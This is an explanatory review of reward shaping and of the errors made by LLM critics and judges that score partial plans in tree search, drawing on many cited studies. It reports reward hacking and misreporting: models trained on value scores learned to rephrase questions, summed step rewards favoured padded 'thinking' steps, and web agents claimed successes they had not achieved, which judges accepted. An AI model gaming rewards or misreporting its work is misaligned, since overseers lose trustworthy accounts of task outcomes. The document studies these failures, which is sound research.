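In a classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the program learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that such failures occur when a program is rewarded for approaching a place but not penalised for leaving it, so it gains reward by going back and forth. In the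 lunch task, a critic that gives 0.4 for every successful booking would favour a plan that books the hall, cancels and books it again.

### Paying for the difference

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. It requires a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. In a critic-guided search, Φ(s) can be the critic's score for the partial solution *s*. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is

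$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, moving from a state that scores 0.3 to one that scores 0.7 earns 0.4, and moving back costs 0.4. The bonuses around any loop therefore sum to zero, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give as the intuition behind the theorem.

The proof rests on adding up the bonuses along a path from *s*₀ to *s*_N:

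$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these potentials cancel and the sum telescopes. Of the two remaining terms, Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan that starts from the same request, so only γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the plan ends, can change the plans' order.

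The guarantee holds when this last term disappears. If the process never stops, the term shrinks to zero with γᴺ, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the process stops, the designer has to set Φ to zero at every ending. Under either condition, any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the shaped reward is also best for the original one. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of bonus gives this guarantee.

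If γ is 1 and the potential in the five-step plan starts at 0 and rises by 0.4 with each of the first four steps, those steps earn the same bonuses as before and the potential reaches 1.6. The fifth step ends the plan, where the potential is 0, so its bonus is −1.6. The bonuses cancel, and the failed plan's total is 0. The correct one-step plan starts and ends at potential 0, so it earns no bonus and keeps its outcome of 1. It now wins by 1 to 0, however many steps the failed plan adds.

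Grześ gives an example of what can happen when the potential of terminal states isn't set to zero. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an ending with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to an ending with reward 100 and potential 10. With discount factor γ, the worse ending is worth 1,000γ after shaping and the better one 100 + 10γ, so shaping picks the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

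The cancellation also requires a state to have the same potential when the search enters it and when it leaves. *Length Value Model* (2026) therefore recommends using a trained, frozen model as the potential and the same discount factor in the bonus as in the original reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a later theorem that allows the potential to change over time, but only if the bonus accounts for the change. A prompted judge can break the condition by scoring the same node differently on two calls. A search program can prevent this by storing each node's score and reusing it.

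### A prompted judge as the potential

The theorem doesn't require Φ to be accurate, which makes it attractive for language models. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply it to a prompted judge that scores an agent's progress towards its current subgoal. They argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong at individual states without changing the set of best policies, so a poor judge can only slow learning. They tested four potentials on a three-state problem, and the best policy never changed, even though one potential had values 10 to 20 times as large as the base reward.

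The toy problem is a weak check of the proof, because the proof assumes a process that never stops and the toy problem ends after two steps. With γ = 0.9 and a potential Φ of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value falls from 0.90 to 0.71. Subtracting Φ(s₀) alone would give −0.10. The other 0.81 is γ²Φ(s₂), the remainder that the proof treats as vanishing. This remainder doesn't change which policy wins here, because the problem has only one end state and the remainder is the same for every policy.

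The bonuses in their formula also don't fully cancel when the subgoal changes, because both terms of each bonus use the subgoal that was active before the step. Suppose the lunch agent has just obtained the forecast. The judge gives this state 1.0 for the subgoal "get the forecast" and 0.2 for the next one, "book the hall". The sum gains 1.0 when the agent enters the state and loses 0.2 when it leaves, so 0.8 remains before discounting. An agent that works through more subgoals collects more of these leftovers, which is the step-bonus problem again. Using the new subgoal in the first term would restore the cancellation.

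Even a correct application does not guarantee that the bonuses help. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that theorems of this kind only identify bonuses that leave the solution unchanged.

### When the search stops early

A tree search rarely follows every branch to the end of the task. Grześ mentions that programs using UCT must cut trajectories off at some depth. When γ = 1, the bonuses along the path to a cut-off node sum to Φ(leaf) − Φ(root), and because the task is unfinished, there is no outcome yet to weigh against them.

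Game programs have long put a heuristic score on the position where a search stops. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) prove that for any fixed depth, potential-based shaping gives each path the same total as such a leaf score, minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. They add that UCT behaves identically under the two schemes. In a language-model search, rewarding each step by the change in the critic's score is therefore equivalent to using only the critic's score at the leaf.

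Suppose the root of the lunch tree has potential 0.3 and finished plans have potential 0. A finished correct plan gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a finished failure gets −0.3. An unfinished plan gets 0.6 if the critic scores it at 0.9, and 0.2 if the critic scores it at 0.5. The correct plan wins as long as the critic scores every unfinished plan below 1. But if the search hasn't found the correct plan yet, the unfinished plan with the highest score wins, whether or not it is viable.

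Grześ's remedy for learning is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. In a search that scores each path by its total, this would remove the critic's influence along with the remainder, because every path through a node *s* would get the same correction, −Φ(s), and selection would depend only on outcomes. Grześ accordingly notes that planning needs a nonzero potential at the cut-off. A truncated search that uses the critic's guidance is therefore also exposed to the critic's mistakes.

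In reinforcement learning the choice is less stark, because many algorithms update their estimates one step at a time. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2003 result that, for some of these algorithms, shaping is equivalent to starting the estimates at Φ and letting experience correct them. LATS does something similar within a search. The judge's score sets a new node's first value, and outcomes then replace it.

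Canonaco and colleagues also work out when a step limit is harmless. In tasks with a goal to reach, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach it within the limit. For other tasks they give a minimum depth at which the best policy stays the best:

$$H > \log_{\gamma}\frac{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{second}}}{\Phi_{\max}+\bar R/(1-\gamma)}$$

The numerator is the lead of the best policy over the runner-up, Φ_max is the largest potential, and R̄ is the largest reward for one step. With γ at 0.9, rewards and potentials of at most 1, and a lead of 0.1, the limit must be at least 45 steps. A tree over a plan with four or eight tool calls is much shallower than that.

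Some designers want the remainder because it can make a short search take account of rewards beyond its cut-off. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) tested this use with hand-written potentials on RockSample, a task in which an agent checks rocks of unknown quality, samples the good ones and leaves the grid. The agent gets 10 points for each good rock it samples, loses 10 for each bad one and gets 10 for leaving. Without shaping, a short search took the certain 10 points for leaving whenever it could. At the shortest depths all three potentials improved the true score, and none ever did significantly worse than no shaping. A potential that discouraged leaving before the agent was sure about the rocks did best by far. The critic's influence at the cut-off thus helps when its scores carry real information about what comes later.

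Sorg and colleagues go further and argue for dropping the potential form. A reward that depends on the whole path can correct errors higher in the tree, such as those from taking too few samples, which a leaf score can't do. Their experiments confirmed that such rewards can outperform leaf scores in UCT. But they tuned the rewards against the true objective, and a critic's raw scores have not been tuned this way.

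Work on language-model reasoning doesn't always account for the remainder left when the shaping bonuses are summed. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a proof of policy invariance for rewards from a model that scores reasoning. In its derivation, the bonuses for a complete response add up to the model's score for the final response, but policy invariance requires that term to be zero. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping as a model of what a good step signal should look like and claims no formal guarantee from it.

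### Sum, mean, minimum or last step

Many systems use a simple rule to reduce a plan's step scores to one number, instead of using potentials. The choice of rule alone can change which plan wins, as the table shows for four made-up plans. One rule in the table is the product, which treats each score as the probability that the step is correct.

| Plan | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last |
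|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and mediocre | 0.6 six times | **3.60** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Good with one bad step | 0.95, 0.95, 0.25, 0.90 | 3.05 | **0.76** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Short and steady | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.70 | **0.70** | **0.49** | 0.70 |
| Bad start, good finish | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.14 | **0.95** |

Summing the critic's step scores favours longer plans. Averaging them doesn't, but good steps can offset a fatal one, and a plan can raise its mean by adding easy, high-scoring steps. Extra steps can't raise the minimum or the product, but both rules favour short plans because each further step is another chance for a low score. They also penalise a mistake even if the plan later corrects it. Using only the last step's score avoids that penalty. This suits a critic that estimates the value of the plan so far, but fails with one that judges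 only the latest step. With that critic, a lunch plan that books the garden in the rain and then sends a well-written email would get a high score for the email.

The evidence from trained PRMs fits this distinction. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that, for a PRM trained on success rates from sampled continuations, scoring a solution by its last step worked better than taking the minimum or product of its step scores. Earlier work had found the minimum best, and the paper attributes the difference to the labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found the last-step rule weak for PRMs trained on human step labels and much better for PRMs with automatic labels. It also found that the minimum worked well in best-of-N, and the product in weighted voting, where candidates with the same final answer pool their scores. *SCAN* (2025) found that weighted voting with the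 minimum worked better than picking the response with the highest minimum. Voting needs answers that match, as in mathematics, but two correct lunch plans may differ in every line.

The most direct comparison of sum and minimum comes from training rather than search. *Stop Summation* (2025) used a trained PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. With summed rewards, training collapsed by step 25. With a reward that approximates the minimum, it stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but by step 270 it had failed too, with the PRM's reward rising while the rate of verified answers fell sharply. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, explains that the minimum works better because a sum lets a model make up for wrong steps with a few high-scoring ones, such as "thinking" steps that never solve the problem. Search doesn't change the model's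 weights, so it can't collapse in the same way, but a sum can still lead it to choose a plan padded with high-scoring steps.

### Rewarding progress

Critics that score a state's value create another problem for beam search, because a high score may reflect earlier steps rather than the latest one. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two partial solutions in a beam of width two. A step from the first lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the second raises it by 0.20. If the first solution was already far enough ahead, ranking by value keeps the step that lowered its chance of success and drops the second solution.

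Setlur and colleagues propose to reward the change:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here V^μ(s) is the chance that a model μ, the *prover*, reaches a correct answer from *s*, and Q^μ(s,a) is its chance after step *a*. The prover is a different model or procedure from π, the model that writes the steps. The search ranks each candidate step by Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a), where Q^π(s,a) is the writer's own chance of success after the step, A^μ(s,a) is the progress measured by the prover, and α is the weight on progress.

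Progress in this sense is a potential difference with Φ = V^μ and γ = 1. Its sum over a complete solution is the outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success, so exact progress rewards would not change the ranking of complete solutions. But the beam search uses each step's progress separately, so progress can change which partial solutions survive, as intended.

The choice of prover matters because a very weak prover fails from almost any point in a solution and a very strong one succeeds from almost any point, so a single step barely changes either one's chance of success. One prover that Setlur and colleagues use is best-of-K, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any is correct. If one step leaves the writer with a 20% chance of success and another leaves it with 40%, the gap is 20 percentage points for a single attempt. With four attempts, the chances become 59% and 87%, a gap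 of 28 points. With 32 attempts, both are above 99.9%, and the gap is less than 0.1 points. In their experiments with the smallest model, K = 4 did better than 2 or 32. For their largest model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than one of the model's own size.

Rewarding the change in value is safer than rewarding the value itself. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on the value Q^μ from a strong prover, the models learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so every useless step received a high score even though the change in value was zero.

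The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark, with trained verifiers predicting both quantities. Beam search with progress rewards was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient according to the abstract, but the results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest, measured against best-of-128. Training with progress scores as rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with outcome scores alone, and raised accuracy by more than 6%. These 2024 results are from fairly small models and don't show how well a prompted judge would estimate progress.

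The later paper *SHAPE* (2026) also rewards increases in the potential of a chain of reasoning, with a discount that depends on length. But it derives its step signal from rules rather than from a trained PRM, on the grounds that PRMs need expensive labels and remain open to reward hacking.

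## What errors do critics make when they judge unfinished work?

A search that stops before its plans are finished depends on the critic's scores being right. One way to sort the possible errors is to write the score that a critic gives a partial solution *s* on a single query as

$$\hat v(s) = v(s) + b(s) + \varepsilon$$

where *v*(*s*) is the true chance of success from *s*. The term ε is random error, which changes from query to query and averages out to zero. The term *b*(*s*) is systematic error, which stays the same. If a program queries the critic *n* times and takes the average, the typical size of the random error falls by a factor of √*n*, but *b*(*s*) doesn't change. Suppose a critic overrates the garden booking by 0.2, and its scores also scatter with a standard deviation of 0.15. After nine queries the scatter of the average is down to 0.05, but the average is still 0.2 too high.

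### Random error and repeated queries

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often two prompted judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, change their verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. Each judge compared the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task. The medians were lower, at 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge had eight tasks with rates above 20%. Setting the temperature to zero made the verdicts more consistent but did not eliminate the changes.

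The design probably makes these judges look less stable than they would be in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, which may explain some of the instability. Still, sibling nodes in a search tree can be just as close in quality, for example when they hold two wordings of the same forecast request.

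In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight prompted judges three times each on the same material. The most stable judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. It was more consistent on SummaC, where a judge only has to decide whether a summary agrees with its source. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.79 on SummaC and 0.56 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.33 on SummaC and 0.27 on MT-Bench.

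Their results also suggest that random error is the smaller part of the problem. On SummaC, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad summaries, from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3 and from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama. Most of the mistakes remained. More votes would remove more of the random error, and Yagubyan needed 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. But the verdict a judge gives most often may still be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for multi-turn transaction agents, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude missed most of the real errors in model responses, and repeated sampling did not help.

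Random error matters less when a designer averages scores over many items. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 items per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not close competitors. A search has fewer scores to average. In MCTS, a node near the root collects the scores of everything below it, so much of the random error cancels there, but a new leaf has only one score.

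Running the critic at temperature zero, as SPIRAL does, makes a search easier to reproduce but does not make the scores more accurate. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's SummaC test, all three judges did slightly worse with sampling turned off than in an average sampled run. The error from a single draw remained but no longer appeared as variation between runs.

### Coarse scores and ties

A prompted judge that can give any score from 0 to 1 tends to give only a few distinct scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 66.5% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt received identical scores. With about 20 distinct scores and four candidates per prompt, nearly every prompt had a tie for first place, and the choice among the tied candidates was effectively random.

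Ties do harm when the tied candidates differ in quality, as they often do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined a judge that scores transcriptions of table images, whose true quality a program can measure against a reference. On two datasets, the judge gave the same score to 49.1% and 37.5% of pairs of differing transcriptions. Among pairs whose true quality differed by more than 0.05, it still tied 42.2% and 23.6%. When the judge picked the best of eight transcriptions for each of 40 tables, its picks were no better than random ones, although a test this small could have missed a gain of about 0.01.

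Tied scores can hide a difference that shows up in the judge's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might give, so two plans can both have 8 as their most likely score while one has a much higher chance of a 9. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of this distribution worked better than the most likely score, and that ties explained the difference. When the most likely scores didn't tie, they were about as accurate as the mean. Using a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one also produced far fewer ties.

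Asking the judge to compare two candidates directly also breaks ties, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that this recovered some of the lost signal. But a judge that has to choose will often name a winner even when the candidates hardly differ. In Yagubyan's tests, judges picked winners between answers whose average scores were only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports judges that prefer the answer they had scored lower, and cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking fits such a cycle, so a search that relies on comparisons needs a separate rule for handling cycles.

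### Distance from the end

The measurements above come from prompted judges reading finished work. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi measured how well a trained PRM judges unfinished work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to 23 sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and its companion PRM scored each step. The correlation between a step's score and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

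Cinquin and colleagues suggest that the PRM's training did not properly work out which steps lead to success. But even a perfect critic's correlation would fall towards the start, because more can still go wrong after an early step. If the score equals the true chance of success *p*, its correlation with the final outcome is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(p)}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}}$$

where sd(*p*) is the standard deviation of *p* across partial solutions and *p̄* is its average. Suppose that early in the work half of the partial solutions have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. A perfect critic's correlation is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Near the end, when the chances have moved to 90% and 10%, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

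The solutions also averaged only 9.7 steps, so only longer solutions have a point ten steps before the end, and those may be for harder problems. The drop from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore shows that early scores predict the outcome less well, but not how much of this is due to error in the PRM.

The search results are better evidence against the PRM. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the 23 sets and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it generated.

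| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight solutions correct | 79.8 | 82 |
| Best-of-8, PRM score of the last step | 72.7 | 82 |
| Majority vote of eight, no critic | 71.4 | 82 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8 to 71.9 | 202 to 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best of 6 next steps, one at a time | 71.6 | 56 |
| Best of 20 next steps, one at a time | 71.2 | 187 |
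| Best-first search | 46.0 to 48.1 | 652 to 680 |

The eight solutions included a correct one for 79.8% of problems, but the PRM's pick was correct for 72.7%. The PRM missed a correct finished solution on about 7% of problems, and its picks were only 1.3 points more accurate than a majority vote without a critic. A better critic might not be able to close the whole 7-point gap, because some of the problem sets are multiple choice and a flawed solution can reach the right answer by chance. Eight random guesses among five options would include the right one 83% of the time. On AQuA, which has five options per question, the gap was 18 points.

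The PRM had more trouble judging unfinished work. When the search took the highest-scoring next step at each point, giving the PRM 20 candidates instead of 6 did not raise accuracy, although a critic that ranked steps well should benefit from a wider choice. Cinquin and colleagues think it unlikely that the writing model had no better steps to offer, because so many of its sets of eight solutions included a correct one.

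Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution in the tree, did worst and reached an answer on only 53% to 57% of problems. This is probably because short partial solutions, in which little had gone wrong yet, outscored longer ones, so the search kept returning to them.

This version of MCTS avoids scoring unfinished solutions by completing each one and passing only the PRM's final score back up the tree, which uses 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8. Its average is lower than best-of-8's because of one set, the science and mathematics questions in the MMLU exam benchmark, where MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. The extra computation produced no clear gain in either case.

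The PRM also did worse on material unlike its training sets, GSM8K and MATH. The published correlations between the last step's score and correctness average 0.63 on those two sets and 0.47 on the other 21. But the 21 range from 0.14 to 0.70, with the highest on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems much like those in GSM8K. How closely new problems resemble the training problems may therefore matter more than whether they come from the same collection. The PRM did better on familiar problems only within about 30 steps of the end. At earlier steps, the correlation was equally low for both groups. These results all come from one PRM and one writing model, and they may not carry over to prompted judges.

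### Order, length, style and authority

A judge comparing two candidates may favour one because of its position. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of tasks, while the newer GPT-4.1-mini did so on 59%, which is within the range of chance. This bias has since become much smaller. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured an order effect of at most 6 for each of five prompted judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for older ones. Position bias does not affect critics that score one node at a time, as those in LATS and SPIRAL do.

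Length affects judges less predictably. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of them. Gemini and Llama judges favoured the padded answer (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude favoured the unpadded one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. The five 2026 judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* all penalised padding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found no length bias above 0.010 on its own measure.

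Deeper nodes in a tree contain more text, so when a search compares nodes at different depths, a judge's bias for or against longer text would become a bias for or against deeper plans. A designer therefore has to test the particular judge that the search will use.

Authority and tone biases have not followed the same trend. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias as relying on prestigious sources, or on phrases such as "studies show", regardless of whether the content is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that 2026 judges react to authority and emotional tone no less strongly than older judges do. For tone, differences between items accounted for 90% of the variation in how often verdicts changed. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Even when the average bias is small, a few wordings can therefore sway nearly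 every judge, and a search that tries many wordings has more chances to find one.

A judge with little surface bias can still be inaccurate. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* had small length biases, but their results varied widely on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons with known answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Checking only for order and length effects would miss most of that difference.

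### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons at length before answering may be less easily distracted. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a small prompted judge, Qwen3-4B, with and without its "thinking" mode. The study took 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, added one distraction at a time, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. The distractions included a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, a famous name attached to an answer, and an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter.

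| Change to the comparison | Verdict unchanged, no thinking (%) | Verdict unchanged, thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Named author | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Author's social group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding added to the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Average | 85.3 | 91.1 |

On average, thinking helped against every distraction, though padding was the most disruptive with or without it. On difficult chat questions, however, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than with it off. Thinking also used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computing, and a search needs the extra computing at every node the critic scores.

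Consistency measures only whether a verdict stays the same. A judge that always picks the worse plan is perfectly consistent, and so is one that always picks the plan with more tool calls. Jayarao and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, and for this model it improved too, from 60% to 79% on the difficult chat questions. But the smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 47% on those questions with thinking on, below chance. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports self-consistency separately from agreement with human ratings for two small judges that scored each answer three times.

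### When one model writes and judges

SPIRAL and LATS use the same language model to write plans and to score them. Several studies had reported that prompted judges prefer their own output, but a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

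Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 95% of the time when it did the same. On the other two tasks, the figures were between 81% and 89%. Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task.

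When Qwen2.5-72B judged comparisons in which its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of the mathematics cases and 73% of the factual ones. Stronger models were in this situation less often, but when they were, they tended to favour their own wrong answers more. Chen and colleagues found that having the judge reason before its verdict reduced the error.

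*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours that answer just as much, authorship can't be the reason. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

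Some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54%, against about 34% for other models' wrong answers, though only 20 examples qualified for this test. Llama 3.3 70B supported its own wrong answers slightly less than other models'. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict did not always help and sometimes increased the Qwen models' self-preference. Chen and colleagues' remedy may therefore be less reliable than it first appeared.

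In a tree search, self-preference in this narrow sense may hardly matter. If one model writes every candidate and the critic adds the same bonus to each, the ranking of siblings stays the same. The bonus has an effect only when the search compares candidates from different models or stops once a score passes a fixed threshold.

The other 90% is more concerning because it suggests that a judge is least reliable on the problems it cannot solve itself, which are the ones where the writing model most needs a critic's help. Suppose a planner, a simulator and a critic each have a 30% chance of missing a certain mistake. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time, but if the same model plays all three roles and one gap in its knowledge causes every miss, they all miss it 30% of the time.

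Using a different model as the critic reduces this overlap but may not remove it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a study of rubric grading in which about 96% of language-model verdicts repeated the wrong answers that another model had given most confidently. Those items were probably unusually misleading, so the overlap may be lower on ordinary ones.

### Evidence that a model made up

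A critic can score only the text it receives. Suppose the simulator in the lunch task writes "Saturday: dry" when the real forecast is rain. The critic's input is the same as it would be on a dry Saturday, so even a more capable critic must give the garden booking the same score in both cases, apart from random error.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how easily a test can make a judge seem to detect faults it cannot see. He built a scripted customer-support desk, took correct runs and inserted one fault into each. A prompted judge with 14 billion parameters was given only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because its input was identical. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates, which he calls paired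 discrimination and which was zero for these faults.

When prompted to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 correct runs. Scripted faults are probably easier to spot than natural faults, but the experiment shows that access to the relevant evidence can matter more than the choice of model.

In a simulated search, checking each step can reveal only faults visible in the text, such as the wrong filename in SPIRAL's "movie.mp4" plan, and not whether an invented tool response, such as the colour of a car, is true.

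### Judges on whole agent runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 prompted judges on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, on tasks that included shopping, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Experts labelled each run as a success or a failure, and when two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed 89.3% of the time. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it called successful had failed (a precision of 70% or less). The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the real successes.

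The benchmarks' own rule-based checks made the opposite kind of error. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule, for example, accepted the name of a national park but rejected a full sentence that gave the same name. A search may use such checks as its outcome reward, so that reward can also be wrong, though it is more likely to miss a success than to count a failure as a success.

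Some of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. One user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter but claimed that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges also missed parts of the request, as when a user asked to buy a box of cereal and the agent only added it to the cart. More generally, irrelevant text or an agent's description of its own work can sway prompted judges.

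Judges may be less precise when they rely on second-hand evidence. One of the 12 judges, NNetNav, read a language model's summaries of how the page had changed. Its precision was 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for a judge that used the same Llama 3.3 model but read the structure of the final page. The two designs also differ in their prompts and scoring, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. More evidence didn't always improve precision. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot alone and 62.1% when it also received the page structure.

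The judges were much worse at spotting side effects, such as buying items nobody had asked for. Only about 7% of the GPT-4o mini judge's warnings about side effects were correct. In the lunch task, a critic this poor would be little help in telling a plan that booked both venues from one that booked only the hall.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five prompted judges could tell real successes from false ones among agent runs that ended with a claim of success. The runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, where AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random real success above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. Giving a Claude Sonnet judge the full task specification, which was more than the agent had seen, changed its AUROC from 0.640 to 0.632, so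 missing information was not the main problem.

The judges responded to how the agent worded its closing message. Among failed runs, they rated those in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than those in which it claimed success. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges also did poorly on AppWorld, where agents write to a database to signal that they have finished, rather than sending a closing message.

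*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further errors specific to agent runs. Judges may prefer a longer run even if the extra steps add nothing, and they may miss a call to a tool that does not exist or a wrong value passed to a real one.

All of these agent tests gave the judge a completed run. A critic inside a beam search has to judge earlier, for example when the agent has added the cereal to its cart and might still buy it. Adding the cereal is a good sign at that point, and the run fails only if the agent stops there.

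## Why can more search make a critic's errors worse?

Suppose a search produces eight lunch plans, each worth 0.5, and the critic's scores scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.15. The critic has no systematic error, but picking the top score favours plans whose random error happened to be large and positive, so the chosen plan's score tends to overstate its quality. The highest of the eight scores will be about 0.71 on average, and the highest of 64 would be about 0.85.

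Errors in the critic's scores do no harm when the candidate plans are equally good, but they do when an error happens to raise a worse plan's score above a better plan's.

### How many candidates can a critic support?

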